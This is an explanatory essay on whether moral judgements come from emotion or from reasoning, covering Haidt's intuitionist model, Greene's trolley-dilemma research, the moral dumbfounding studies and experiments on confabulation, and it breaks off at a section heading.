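# Emotion, rationalisation and the limits of conscious choice in moral decisions

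## The claim that feeling comes first and reasons follow

A moral judgement is a verdict that an act or a person is right, wrong, good or bad. For much of the later twentieth century, psychologists who studied these verdicts assumed that people reach them by reasoning, by considering who suffers, what is fair and which rules apply. Since about 2001, many psychologists have held instead that a moral judgement usually begins as a quick, often emotional reaction, and that people assemble their reasons afterwards. If that is right, people know less about the sources of their moral views than they think, and it is fair to ask how far they choose their responses to what others do.

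Suppose a car kills a family's dog, and the family eats the body. Someone who hears this may feel at once that it is wrong, and look for a reason only when a friend asks for one. The listener might first say that the meat could have carried disease. When the friend replies that the family cooked it thoroughly, the listener might suggest instead that the children will suffer for it later, while still judging the act wrong.

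The psychologist Jonathan Haidt and two colleagues presented this story and others about offensive but harmless acts to people in Brazil and the United States. *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (Haidt, 2001) reports that most participants said the acts hurt nobody, but still usually called them wrong. Whether watching an act would bother participants predicted their verdicts better than any claim they made about harm.

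People who discuss such cases often run together three claims that need separate evidence:

- Emotion comes first: revulsion at the meal arrives before the verdict and produces it.
- Stated reasons are not the causes: the worry about disease had no part in producing the verdict.
- People therefore do not choose their moral responses.

A stated reason can be accurate even if emotion came first. A man who sees a boy kick a cat may be angry before he has thought anything, but when he says that the kick was wrong because it hurt the cat, he may well be right about what angered him. Stated reasons can also be false without strong emotion. Haidt notes that people tend to credit good-looking strangers with kindness, and when they do, they will probably cite the stranger's manner and never mention the face. The argument that people do not choose their moral responses because feeling comes first also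 assumes that a response is chosen only if conscious reasoning produced it on the spot, but choosing a response can mean other things.

Post-hoc reasoning begins after a judgement and serves to justify it. A person who wrongly presents such reasons as the cause of the judgement is rationalising. A reason found after the judgement may still be a good one, because its timing is relevant to how the person reached the judgement but does not settle whether the judgement is correct.

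### Hume, Kohlberg and Zajonc

The eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume held that people recognise virtue and vice much as they recognise beauty, by an immediate feeling. He argued that reason only supplies facts. A ruler can learn through reason that an order will kill thousands, but unless he cares about those people, the information gives him no motive to hold back. Hume wrote in *A Treatise of Human Nature* that "reason is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". His later work on morals was milder and gave reason a larger, though still subordinate, role.

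The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg took the opposite side, and his approach dominated moral psychology for decades. He interviewed people about dilemmas such as that of Heinz, who must decide whether to break into a druggist's shop for a drug that may save his dying wife. Kohlberg found a progression through six levels in their answers. Young children judge acts by the consequences for themselves. As they learn to see a situation from other people's positions, they move on to conventional morality, and some later reach principles that go beyond convention. In this scheme, people take emotion into account but decide by reasoning. Kohlberg thought interviews could capture this reasoning because he believed it was conscious and used ordinary moral language. If people put their reasons together after the verdict, then his interviews recorded how people of different ages justify their judgements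 rather than what causes them.

In 1980 the psychologist Robert Zajonc restated Hume's position in modern terms. He argued that feeling and thought are partly separate systems and that feeling has priority. In his view, feeling evolved first, appears first in infants, reacts sooner to a stimulus, and tends to win when the two conflict. Later experiments on automatic evaluation fit part of this. A pleasant or unpleasant word, face or photograph, shown very briefly, changes how long people take to evaluate whatever comes next, which indicates that they evaluate the first item within about a quarter of a second. But a photograph of a snake is much simpler than a broken promise, so extending the result to moral judgement took a further argument.

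### Haidt's social intuitionist model

Haidt supplied that argument in 2001. He defines moral reasoning as conscious, deliberate and effortful mental activity, and a moral intuition as a moral judgement that appears in the mind without the person being aware of the steps that led to it. His central claim is that intuitions cause moral judgements and that reasoning follows when needed. He calls the theory the social intuitionist model because much of the reasoning it describes takes place between people.

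The model consists of six processes, or "links", and an everyday case adapted from one of Haidt's own can illustrate them all. A woman tells her friend Tom that Robert has mistreated her. Tom condemns Robert at once, without any sense of having reasoned about it (the intuitive judgement link). He is swayed partly because someone he likes has condemned Robert. This influence needs no argument, and Haidt counts it as a separate process (social persuasion). When a colleague asks Tom what was so bad about it, he searches for arguments for the side he has already taken (post hoc reasoning). He then gives them to the colleague, who may be persuaded (reasoned persuasion). Haidt suspects that such arguments work mostly by getting the listener to see the case in a way that triggers a new intuition, and much less by their logic. He cites Martin Luther King's "I Have a Dream" speech, whose images and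 metaphors led white Americans to feel that segregation was unjust.

Those four processes form the core of the model. Haidt adds two that happen within one person's mind, which he expects to be rarer. In private reflection, Tom may imagine the quarrel from Robert's position and have a second intuition that contradicts his first. He can then go with the stronger intuition or apply a principle. Haidt's example is abortion, which may feel wrong to someone thinking about the fetus and right when they think about the woman. They go back and forth, building a case for each side, until one feels right. In reasoned judgement, Tom may use logic alone to reach a verdict that contradicts his intuition. Haidt expects this mainly when the intuition is weak and the person has attention to spare. When the intuition is strong, he thinks, people tend to profess the reasoned view while their original reaction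 persists.

Haidt gives four reasons for doubting that reasoning causes moral judgement. One is that psychologists had studied reasoning and neglected a second process that runs alongside it. For example, people who watch a stranger for as little as five seconds form nearly the same impression as they do after long observation. Haidt also suspects that the standard interview creates the reasoning it records, because a stranger who challenges every answer forces people to argue in a way that gossip with a friend does not.

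Another argument for this claim is that people usually reason to defend a side. In a 1979 experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper, students with strong opinions on the death penalty read research that supported both sides. They accepted the findings that suited them and criticised the rest. Haidt compares people who reason this way to lawyers defending a client. The comparison is apt, but the students already held their opinions when the experiment began. The experiment shows how people protect a moral view, but it doesn't show whether they first reached that view by intuition, by argument or by hearing it at home.

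Haidt's third reason is that people readily give explanations that cannot be correct. A young child may say that hitting is wrong "because she'll get punished". Yet children of the same age say that hitting would be wrong even if nobody punished it or an adult ordered it. They therefore cannot be judging by fear of punishment, and the child is more likely repeating a reason that adults have given. This is his best evidence from within morality itself. It counts against the stated reason, but it is not evidence that an emotion is the real cause.

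The last reason is that moral reasoning may not be what makes people behave well. Better moral reasoners do behave somewhat better, but scores on Kohlberg's interviews also correlate with IQ, at about 0.3 to 0.5, so intelligence might explain both the reasoning and the behaviour. Psychopaths can be clever, know the rules and understand the harm they do, yet not care. But this evidence is about action rather than judgement. A psychopath may correctly judge that theft is wrong and steal anyway because he has no motive to act on that judgement.

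Haidt drew much of this evidence from research outside morality, so he presented the model as a plausible alternative rather than established fact. He intended it only to describe how people judge, not to recommend that they judge this way, and he accepted that following one's intuitions can lead to disastrous public policy.

Haidt's model gives reasoning a good deal of influence, though many readers took him to deny it any. Four of the six links involve reasoning, and in three of those (reasoned persuasion, private reflection and reasoned judgement) the reasoning has real effects on someone's judgement. When Saltzstein and Kasachkoff charged the model with leaving no role for reasoning, Haidt answered in *The emotional dog gets mistaken for a possum* that they had attacked a stripped-down version of it. On his research page, *Moral Psychology*, he sums up his position as "intuitive primacy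 (but not dictatorship)". In *Moral Psychology Must Not Be Based on Faith and Hope* (2010), he also rejected a proposal to treat reasoning and intuition as equal partners, calling the partnership "far from equal". He doubts that people with a strong intuition and nobody to disagree with will often reason their way out of it.

### Switch, Footbridge and the dual-process model

The philosopher and psychologist Joshua Greene also gives emotion a large part in moral judgement, but he gives private reasoning more of a role. His theory grew out of two sacrificial dilemmas from the philosophers Philippa Foot and Judith Jarvis Thomson, in which harming one person would save several others. In Switch, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and the only way to save them is to hit a switch that diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In Footbridge, the only way to save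 the five is to push a large stranger off a bridge into the trolley's path. Most people approve of hitting the switch and disapprove of the push, although each would kill one person to save five.

Philosophers have looked for a principle that would justify the difference. One candidate is that the push uses a man as a means, while the death in Switch is a side effect. Thomson's loop case challenges this principle. In it, the side track rejoins the main line ahead of the five, so the trolley would still kill them if the body of the person on the side track didn't stop it. That person is also used as a means, yet most people still approve of turning the trolley.

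In *An fMRI Investigation of Emotional Engagement in Moral Judgment*, Greene and colleagues (2001) set aside the search for a justification and proposed a psychological cause. They suggested that the thought of pushing someone to his death stirs more emotion than the thought of hitting a switch. To generalise the idea, they called a dilemma "personal" if the act would probably cause serious bodily harm to a particular person or group, and if that harm would not result from deflecting an existing threat onto someone else. They described the distinction as a "first cut".

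This led to the dual-process model, in which quick emotional responses and slower deliberation (conscious, effortful weighing of reasons) tend to yield different moral judgements. Greene (2013), in *Beyond Point-and-Shoot Morality*, compares the mind to a camera with automatic settings, which are efficient but inflexible, and a manual mode, which is flexible but inefficient. According to the model, nearly everyone has a strong negative reaction to the push in Footbridge, and few people override it. Switch provokes little or no such reaction, so people decide by weighing five lives against one. Greene calls judgements "consequentialist" if they are easy to defend by pointing to the best overall outcome, and "deontological" if they are easier to defend by appeal to rights and duties. The labels describe only the verdict, so a person with no ethical theory can make either kind of judgement.

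*The Secret Joke of Kant's Soul* contrasts Greene's view with Kohlberg's and Haidt's. Kohlberg's theories suggest that consequentialist and deontological judgements both come from reasoning, and Haidt's suggests that both come mainly from emotion. A long-standing stereotype associates consequentialism with emotion, because of Hume, and deontology with reason, because of Kant. Greene reverses the stereotype. He thinks consequentialist judgement still involves feeling, since a person must care about the five lives to count them. He suspects that this feeling works like a currency, giving each outcome a weight in the sum, whereas the reaction to the push works like an alarm and counts against the act whatever the sum.

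Greene and Haidt disagree about how often reasoning produces a moral verdict rather than justifying it afterwards. Haidt thinks few people reason their way to a verdict on their own, and that those who do may well be philosophers. Greene thinks almost anyone who considers Switch does so, and that in harder cases emotion and reasoning compete before there is any verdict to rationalise. He agrees with Haidt about deontological philosophy, which he argues is largely rationalisation of emotional responses, but he thinks consequentialist thinking is more likely to involve genuine reasoning.

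### Intuitive, emotional and unconscious

In *The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction*, Rehren (2024) describes the automatic processes in Greene's model as quick, effortless and unconscious. Greene thinks the important ones are also emotional. Because these properties often occur together, it is easy to treat evidence for one as evidence for another.

A judgement is intuitive when a person reaches it without being aware of any steps leading to it. It need not involve emotion. A native speaker can hear that a sentence is ungrammatical without being able to state the rule and without being upset, and Greene and colleagues themselves suggest a loose analogy between grammar and the trolley verdicts. The psychologist Jonathan Baron attributes many moral judgements to simple rules of thumb and does not regard emotion as essential to them. Haidt insists that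 the contrast between intuition and reasoning is not one between emotion and cognition, since emotions also involve processing information. But he also includes a feeling of good or bad, like or dislike, in his definition of intuition, which is one reason intuition and emotion are confused.

Greene uses "emotional" to describe a mental state that by itself inclines a person to act in some way. The idea of a car does not do this on its own, because people sometimes need to approach cars and sometimes to avoid them. An emotional judgement need not be intuitive. An auditor might spend a week on a charity's accounts, conclude through deliberation that the treasurer has robbed it, and only then become furious.

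"Unconscious" describes processes outside awareness, and these occur within deliberation too. Haidt allows that some steps in reasoning may be unconscious and requires only that a few be conscious. A person may also be vividly conscious of an emotion without knowing what caused it.

Cushman, Young and Greene (2010), in *Our multi-system moral psychology*, treat Kohlberg's critics as making two separate challenges. One, that moral judgement is intuitive, draws mainly on people's failure to explain their convictions, and the other, that it is emotional, draws mainly on neuroscience. They argue that intuition and emotion go together in practice, with automatic processes generating the emotional responses and conscious ones applying explicit principles. Their account covers only judgements of physical harm, and this hypothesis could be false even if both challenges to Kohlberg succeed.

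### Order in time and cause

Even if an experiment found that people feel disgust before they reach a verdict, the disgust might not contribute to the verdict. People see lightning before they hear thunder, but the light does not cause the sound; the same electrical discharge causes both. Similarly, noticing that a man has pushed a stranger off a bridge might separately cause a feeling and a verdict, with the feeling coming first.

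Some researchers think moral judgement usually comes before emotion. To be outraged by the push, a person must have registered who did it, whether he meant to and what it caused. Proponents of a "universal moral grammar", an unconscious system that computes verdicts from such facts, conclude that the judgement leads to the emotion. In *The role of emotion in moral psychology*, Huebner, Dwyer and Hauser (2009) similarly argue that emotion often follows moral judgement, and that the evidence shows many correlations between the two but not that judgement requires emotion. The argument has a gap, because a person could register that Robert pushed someone on purpose before judging that he did wrong, and emotion might help produce that judgement.

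In *Judgment Before Emotion*, Cusimano, Magar and Malle (2017) tried to measure directly whether feeling or judgement comes first. In four studies, they had people respond under speed pressure and found that reports of felt emotion came later than judgements that an event was bad, and no sooner than judgements of the person responsible. This counts against the view that people consult a feeling and infer their judgement from it. It is weaker evidence against the view that emotion influences judgement at all, because an emotional process could affect a judgement before the person can recognise and report a feeling.

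Researchers have also misread response times in the other direction. In 2001 Greene's team predicted that people who approve of acts like the push would answer slowly, because they answer against their emotional reaction, and the first data seemed to support this. After McGuire and colleagues reanalysed the data, Greene (2009) conceded that they had overturned his team's interpretation of the response times, but defended the dual-process model by citing later studies of behaviour, brain activity and patients. He has since accepted that neither type of response is reliably faster, but maintains that they come from different processes.

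Claims about the role of emotion also differ in strength. The least controversial, according to Avramova and Inbar in *Emotion and moral judgment*, is that emotions follow from moral judgements, as when witnessing a cruelty upsets someone. A stronger claim is that emotions amplify judgements, so that an act which already seems wrong seems worse. Haidt and Greene need a still stronger claim, that many people would have reached a different verdict without the emotion. Correlations between feelings and verdicts, such as those in the interviews about the dog, are consistent with all three claims. So are brain scans, because, as Cushman and colleagues concede, a consistent association between brain activity and behaviour cannot prove that one causes the other. To find out, a researcher has to change the emotion but not the act, and see whether the judgement changes.

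## People who cannot explain a moral judgement

Some people keep a moral judgement while admitting that they have no reason for it. Psychologists call this moral dumbfounding, and it helped to persuade many of them that moral judgement is intuitive. The argument is that people who condemn an act because of the harm it does should drop the judgement once they accept that it did none. If they keep the judgement after giving up every reason for it, they probably did not base it on those reasons.

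### The Julie and Mark interview

For *Moral dumbfounding*, Björklund, Haidt and Murphy (2000) interviewed about 30 students at the University of Virginia. In the best-known story they used, Julie and Mark, a brother and sister at college, are travelling together in France and decide to have sex once, out of curiosity. Julie is already on the pill, and Mark uses a condom as well. They both enjoy it, decide not to do it again, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. The interviewer asked whether this was OK and then argued against each reason a student gave for condemning it, mostly using details from the story. If students worried about inbreeding, the interviewer pointed to the contraception, and if they predicted emotional damage, to the happy ending. If they called the act disgusting, the interviewer replied that this did not make it wrong.

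At the start, 20% of the students said the act was OK, and by the end 32% did, an increase of about four people. Many of those who still condemned it eventually said they could not explain why but just knew it was wrong. Haidt attributes this to a flash of revulsion at the story, which a reminder about contraception does not remove.

Lund University issued the study as a 29-page departmental report, and no journal published it. In *It's wrong but I can't explain why!*, McHugh (2018) reviewed the direct evidence for dumbfounding and found that it had consisted of this one study, which psychologists and philosophers had been citing for well over a decade.

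### Whether people believed the story

The interview works only if students accept that the act harmed nobody. In *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015) doubted that they do. People fill in a story from what they know of the world, and most people think incest damages families. The researchers gave the story to 24 undergraduates and asked them to rate how believable its assurances were, from 0 (not at all) to 100. The students believed that the siblings would keep their secret (83 on average), but not that the relationship would come through unharmed (25) or that there would be no bad consequences for the siblings and the people close to them (20).

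Haidt could answer that students may start with such doubts, but that the interviewer's arguments remove them. To check this, Royzman and colleagues ran their own version of the interview with 28 students, 21 of whom condemned the act. These students chose their reasons from a printed list and could add others. The interviewer then recited a standard reply, which ended by stating that no harm had occurred or would occur. When asked again for their verdict and reasons, none of the students who heard the reply changed their verdict, but the average number of listed reasons fell from 2.0 to 0.3. During the interview, 15 of the 21 chose a statement that began "I don't have a strong reason at this point", which made them dumbfounded by the original study's standard. Yet when the interviewer asked directly, all 21 said they were unable to believe that the act would have no bad consequences.

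The students had even withdrawn reasons that the interviewer's reply did not answer. An act can be reckless even if it turns out well, and someone who thinks incest is wrong in itself does not need to point to any harm. Ten students had offered a rule of that kind, but seven of them later said that they had no strong reason. When the researchers pointed out the mismatch, the students agreed that they should not have withdrawn their reasons. Most explained that they had felt pressured or had thought they were supposed to answer as if harm were impossible. Royzman and colleagues compare the students' claims to have no strong reason to false confessions.

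This is good evidence that the interview can make people with reasons look as if they have none, but it is not evidence that they condemned the act because they expected harm. Someone who already thinks an act is wrong may expect it to end badly for that reason, and Royzman and colleagues accept that this may have happened with many of their students.

Their last study used a stricter standard. Over six weeks, 53 students filled in three surveys. Students counted as lacking a reason to condemn the siblings only if they believed that the act did no harm and that breaking a moral norm is acceptable when nobody is harmed. Fourteen students met both conditions, and only four of them had condemned the siblings. When interviewed, one of the four withdrew her condemnation, another gave up the principle about harm, and a third said he had only been reporting what society thinks. The fourth saw the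 contradiction and kept both views, so one student in 53, or about 2%, was dumbfounded.

The surveys also bear on Haidt's claim about revulsion. Students who reported more nausea were more likely to condemn the act. But when the researchers considered nausea together with whether students believed the relationship would survive, only the belief was a statistically significant predictor of the verdict. Because there were only 53 students, this is weak evidence that nausea made no difference.

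Part of this dispute is about what counts as a reason. The original team also offered students juice into which they had dipped a sterilised cockroach, and classed those who kept refusing it as dumbfounded. Royzman and colleagues reply that finding a drink revolting is a good reason not to drink it. They also point out that Haidt's later work treats purity as a moral concern in its own right. His questionnaire includes the statement that people should not do disgusting things even if no one is harmed. A student who believed this had a reason to condemn Julie and Mark, but the interviewer had ruled that reason out.

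Even someone who believes the whole story may still have a reason to condemn the act. Stanley, Yin and Sinnott-Armstrong (2019), in *A reason-based explanation for moral dumbfounding*, compare the siblings to a drunk driver who gets home safely. People blame the driver for the risk he took, even though he hurt nobody, and Julie and Mark could not have known beforehand that their night would end well. The researchers asked 238 American adults about a milder version in which the pair are first cousins. People who thought it more likely that harm could have followed tended to judge the act more wrong, with a correlation of 0.64.

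A second group of 205 people also rated their emotions, and their ratings of disgust correlated more strongly with wrongness (0.80) than their ratings of risk did (0.61). These correlations therefore don't favour risk over disgust as the explanation. The two teams measured different things, which may explain why the correlations also seem to conflict with Royzman's result. Royzman and colleagues asked about gagging, nausea and loss of appetite, while Stanley and colleagues asked how disgusted people felt, a word people use for moral contempt as well as physical revulsion.

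Their final experiment is more informative because they varied whether people's attention was drawn to harms that could have happened. People judged the acts more harshly when it was. So at least one reason can affect these verdicts, although thinking about possible harms could also have stirred up more feeling.

Newer work suggests why it is hard to write a story that everyone will find harmless. Dolan (2026), in *New psychology research pinpoints a key factor separating liberal and conservative morality*, reports a study in which liberals and conservatives both based their morality on preventing harm but made different assumptions about what is vulnerable to harm. If that is right, a researcher's statement that nobody was hurt will convince only readers who share the researcher's assumptions about what can be hurt.

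### Endorsing a reason and judging by it

In the main reply to Royzman, *Reasons or rationalizations* (2020), McHugh, McGann and colleagues argue that a person can agree with a reason without having based their judgement on it. Suppose Pat turns down a swim because getting changed and dried is too much effort. His friend John agrees, and adds that a surfing competition will have filled the beach anyway. Pat replies "Yeah exactly!", but the competition had nothing to do with his decision. Similarly, a student who agrees that incest will damage a relationship may have condemned it for some other reason, or for no reason.

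McHugh and colleagues also object to how Royzman's team lowered its count of dumbfounded students from four to one. The interviewers pointed out each student's inconsistency and invited them to revise their answers, which puts pressure on people to appear consistent. Without that step, the rate would have been 4 in 53, or about 8%.

In their own studies, the researchers asked people to write down the reason for their verdict after reading the story and before seeing any counterarguments. They attributed a verdict to a concern about harm or to a moral norm only if the person wrote that reason and endorsed it in a separate question. To measure dumbfounding, they showed people counterarguments and then asked how behaviour that harmed nobody could be wrong. People could answer that there was nothing wrong, that it was wrong and they could give a valid reason, or "It's wrong but I can't think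 of a reason". The researchers counted only the last answer as dumbfounding.

In the largest study, 88 of 502 people (18%) chose that answer. Royzman's rule, which excludes everyone who endorses a reason, left 84 people, nine of whom were dumbfounded. The stricter rule left 294, of whom 52 (18%) were dumbfounded. McHugh and colleagues then tightened the rule again, attributing a verdict to harm only if the person also applied the principle elsewhere, by condemning boxing, contact sports and risky activities in general. That left 345 people, 69 of whom (20%) were dumbfounded.

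To find out which rule sorts people more accurately, the researchers looked at those who had answered that there was nothing wrong with the act. These people did not condemn the act, so a reason for condemning it cannot explain their judgement. Yet across three studies, Royzman's rule excluded between 53% and 56% of them for having such a reason. When people also had to have written the reason down to be excluded, the figure was between 5% and 8%. McHugh and colleagues call these cases false exclusions.

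The comparison shows that people can expect an act to cause harm without judging it wrong, so endorsing a reason is poor evidence of having judged by it. It does not show that the stricter rule correctly classifies people who condemn the act. A rule with two requirements always excludes fewer people than a rule with only one of them, so false exclusions were bound to fall. The opposite mistake may have become more common, because the stricter rule treats people as having no reason if they had one but wrote down a different one or wrote carelessly.

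The boxing requirement is harder to defend. Someone can object to siblings who risk harming their family and still enjoy a boxing match between two trained adults. Very few people think every risk of harm is wrong, and only one of the 111 participants in the first study to use this requirement met it. McHugh and colleagues acknowledge that people may hold narrower principles about harm.

In each study, about 18% of these people said that they could not think of a reason. They answered an online survey, with no interviewer to please, so politeness can't be the whole explanation. Some may have had a reason but doubted that it was "valid" after reading three pages of rebuttals. In all three studies, though, far more of the people who condemned the act said they could give a reason than said they could not.

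These figures exclude people who wrote only that the act was "just wrong" or that it was incest. Counting them would add 50 people to the 88 in the largest study. Royzman and colleagues read such answers as shorthand for a rule, while McHugh and colleagues think that repeating a verdict gives no reason for it. Both views are partly right, because "incest is wrong" explains why someone condemns this act but not why they accept the rule. Royzman's team put that question to students who thought breaking a moral norm was inherently wrong, and 71% of them pointed to bad consequences for people in general.

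Dumbfounding therefore seems to be real but much less common than the original interview suggested. In that interview, 68% of students still condemned the act at the end. For the same story, Royzman's strictest count classes about 2% of participants as dumbfounded, and McHugh's largest study classes about 27% that way if "just wrong" answers count as dumbfounding.

### Other scenarios and other countries

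Until recently all the evidence came from Western samples. In *Just wrong?*, McHugh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) gave the online version to 165 students in China, 181 Indians and 253 people mainly from the Middle East and North Africa. They used the Julie and Mark story, Kohlberg's Heinz dilemma, the Footbridge case, and a story about a laboratory assistant who takes home and eats flesh from a corpse due for disposal. To avoid giving offence, they replaced the incest and cannibalism stories in the third sample with one about a man who breaks a promise to his dying mother to visit her grave every week, and the one about the family who eat their dead dog.

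The table gives the share of people in each sample who said that the act was wrong but that they couldn't think of a reason.

| Scenario | China | India | Mainly Middle East and North Africa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heinz steals the drug | 19% | 11% | 12% |
| Footbridge | 21% | 26% | 19% |
| Incest | 17% | 18% | not used |
| Cannibalism | 31% | 24% | not used |
| Broken promise | not used | not used | 9% |
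| Eating the dog | not used | not used | 16% |

The Chinese figures come from only 42 students. The other 123 read just the cannibalism story, and 38% of them were dumbfounded. Between 39% and 50% of the people who received several stories gave the dumbfounded answer at least once.

The Indian results fit poorly with Haidt's explanation. If revulsion at a broken taboo is what leaves people without reasons, incest should dumbfound far more of them than pushing a man off a bridge to save five lives. The push dumbfounded 26% of the Indian participants and incest 18%. Much of that gap arises because 40% ended up seeing nothing wrong with the incest, against 23% for the push, and so had nothing to explain. Among those who still objected, the rates were 34% for the push and 30% for incest. Even equal rates would count against a purely disgust-based account, because the push is not disgusting in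 the way that incest is. The results do not count against emotion in general, since the negative reaction to the push in Greene's model need not be disgust.

It is odd that people are dumbfounded by Footbridge, since the obvious reason not to push the man is that it kills him. People who said they could not think of a reason may have meant that they had none strong enough to outweigh five lives. If so, this answer was given both by people who had no reason and by people who had one but expected to lose the argument.

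Henderson (2024), in *Impact of Religiosity on Moral Dumbfounding*, suggests that people in religious cultures may escape dumbfounding because they can appeal to purity and respect, while the standard counterarguments deal mostly with harm. In the same data, most of the Indian participants were Hindu and most of the third sample were Muslim, yet each story still dumbfounded some people in both groups. Religion might still lower the rate. The participants were mostly students or graduates, and those outside China answered in English, so they may not be typical of their countries.

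### Moral judgement as learned categorisation

The seven experiments in McHugh's thesis tested two explanations of dumbfounding based on existing theories and gave weak support to both. McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2021) offer another explanation in *Moral judgment as categorization (MJAC)*. They propose that judging an act wrong means placing it in a category, and that people learn to do this the same way they learn any other category.

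The theory starts from the example of things to pack in a suitcase. People don't ordinarily think of a toothbrush as something to pack, but a frequent traveller has packed so often that the right items come to mind at once. On this theory, people learn moral categories through the same kind of repetition. Each time someone treats an act as wrong, they get better at recognising that kind of act as wrong, until they do so without thinking. They can treat an act as wrong without saying or even thinking the word "wrong". If a colleague starts passing on something she was told in confidence and you change the subject, you have treated what she did as wrong.

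This would explain why people struggle to give reasons for condemning taboo acts. In 2016 a committee of the Scottish Parliament took less than a minute to reject a petition to legalise incest between consenting adults. Most conversations about incest are probably just as brief, so people who are used to treating it as wrong have had almost no practice at explaining why. By contrast, people often argue about when stealing is justified, and in the Indian sample the Heinz dilemma left the fewest people without a reason. The footbridge dilemma fits this explanation less well because discussing it isn't taboo, although people do learn very early that killing is wrong.

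McHugh and colleagues expect the same thing to happen outside morality, and cite some evidence that it does. In one line of research, people struggled to explain why they did or did not count an imagined animal as a cat. In another, people were surprised by how poorly they could explain things they thought they understood, an effect psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. Neither case involves disgust or any other strong feeling.

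Emotion has a smaller role in this theory than in Haidt's. Someone who has often felt disgust at a kind of act may come to judge it wrong more readily when they feel disgust again, but the category can form without any such feeling. The category can also begin with deliberation. A person who has consciously applied a rule many times may come to apply it automatically and no longer be able to say where the verdict comes from.

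There is still little evidence for the theory. The theory predicts that dumbfounding will occur with many kinds of story and in many countries, and the 2023 study found this, but other intuitionist theories could also explain that result. McHugh and colleagues also suggest that rates are low because most people are good at making up reasons. That may be true, but then neither a high rate nor a low one would count against the theory. A better test would be to have people discuss a taboo at length over several weeks and see whether fewer of them are dumbfounded by it afterwards.

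### What the lack of a reason shows

Native speakers follow rules of grammar that they cannot state. Similarly, many experienced cyclists do not know that they steer slightly to the right before turning left. Both are responding consistently to relevant features of the situation, rather than acting at random or on a burst of feeling, even though they cannot describe how they do it.

When someone condemns Julie and Mark and can't say why, the judgement was probably intuitive. The steps behind it might have involved disgust, a rule against incest, or a rough sense of how such things usually turn out, but we can't tell from the interview which of these were involved. The interview is evidence that moral judgements can be intuitive, though people have often mistaken it for evidence that these judgements are emotional.

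The comparison with skills may also make moral intuition look more trustworthy than it is. A cyclist who steers badly finds out by falling off. Native speakers can hardly all be wrong about their own grammar, since their usage determines what is correct. But a whole society can be wrong about what is immoral. Many people once felt certain that marriage between races was wrong, and agreeing with one another made them more confident. A judgement held without a reason may still be true, but there is good cause to examine it.

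Dumbfounding also reveals less about stated reasons than it first seems to. If a student mentions inbreeding, concedes the point about contraception and still condemns the act, then inbreeding was not essential to the verdict. It may still have contributed, alongside other causes that were sufficient without it. People who end up dumbfounded have also stopped rationalising, because they admit that they have no reason when they could have made one up. There is more doubt about the many people who give a reason fluently. An interviewer can test whether such a reason is good, but not whether it led to the judgement. To find that out, a researcher needs to know the real cause independently of what the person says about it.

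## Experiments that test whether stated reasons are the real ones

Experimenters can check people's stated reasons for a choice if they have arranged its cause. They usually split people into groups and change one detail for one group. If that group chooses differently, the detail made the difference, and the experimenters can see whether anyone mentions it when asked for their reasons. The other method is to deceive people about what they chose. If someone gives fluent reasons for an answer they never gave, those reasons cannot have led to their actual answer.

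Psychologists call it confabulation when a person sincerely gives a false explanation of their own choice or judgement. Both designs can reveal it, but neither shows whether the real cause was an emotion.

### Stockings and split brains

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their choices. In their best-known study, they laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked 52 passers-by which was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, yet nobody gave its position as a reason. When asked whether position could have affected their choice, nearly everyone denied it.

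Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explain their own choices much as they would explain a stranger's, by thinking of a plausible cause. In another of their studies, students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby. Some versions left out a description of the baby's messy crib. The description had no detectable effect on how moving students found the scene, but 86% of those who had read it said it had added to the impact. The experimenters then showed it to students who had not read it, and they predicted almost the same effect, so the first group seem to have been guessing too.

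One of Nisbett and Wilson's examples concerns moral behaviour. Latané and Darley found in many experiments that people are less likely to help someone in distress when more bystanders are present. When Latané and Darley asked their participants about this "subtly, directly, tactfully, bluntly", the participants kept denying that the other people had affected them. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that people may have a motive for denying that something so trivial kept them from helping.

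Comparing groups shows that a detail influenced people's answers, but not which people it influenced. Nisbett and Wilson had students memorise word pairs such as "ocean-moon" and later asked them to name a detergent, among other things. The pairs doubled the share of students who gave target answers such as "Tide", from 10% to 20% on average. Hardly anyone mentioned the pairs when explaining their answers, and students gave reasons such as "My mother uses Tide". But about half of the students who gave a target answer would have given it without the pairs, so some of them may have stated their real reasons.

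*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) disputes what the people who chose the stockings got wrong, arguing that sceptics about introspection confuse the causes of a decision process with the process itself. Nisbett and Wilson suggest that people may have been "shopping around", holding off on the first pairs they saw and favouring later ones. Someone who did this could truthfully report comparing the pairs and liking the last one best, without knowing that the order had influenced the comparison. This is a fair defence of introspection, but it is less useful for defending moral reasons. A juror who wonders whether the defendant's race affected her verdict is asking about causes, and she cannot answer that question by accurately remembering how she weighed the evidence.

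Researchers can know what caused an individual split-brain patient's choice. Surgeons have cut these patients' corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that connects the two halves of the brain, to treat severe epilepsy. The neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga and his colleagues could then show a picture to only one hemisphere. The left hemisphere controls the right hand and usually speech, and the right hemisphere controls the left hand.

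*Divergent hemispheric reasoning strategies* retells the best-known case. The experimenters showed a chicken claw to a patient's left hemisphere and a snow scene to his right, and asked him to point to matching cards. His right hand chose a chicken and his left hand chose a shovel. Asked why, he said the claw went with the chicken, and you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. The snow scene had never reached the hemisphere that controlled his speech. *A little history goes a long way* describes a patient who stood up after his right hemisphere received the written command "stand up", and who explained that he had needed to stretch.

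Researchers still disagree about whether the operation leaves a person with two separate streams of consciousness. *A little history goes a long way* calls it unresolved whether this happens in all such patients, since some brains may have reorganised to compensate. *Split-Brain*, a 2020 review, traces the idea to early tests of vision and touch, where each hemisphere mostly processes information from the opposite side. The evidence of confabulation doesn't depend on the answer, because it requires only that the information did not reach the hemisphere that controls speech. A more serious limitation is that the patient had to explain why his own hand was pointing at a shovel without information that would not be cut off in this way in an intact brain. These cases therefore show how readily people invent explanations when they don't have the real one, but not how often that happens in ordinary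 life.

### A survey that reversed people's moral answers

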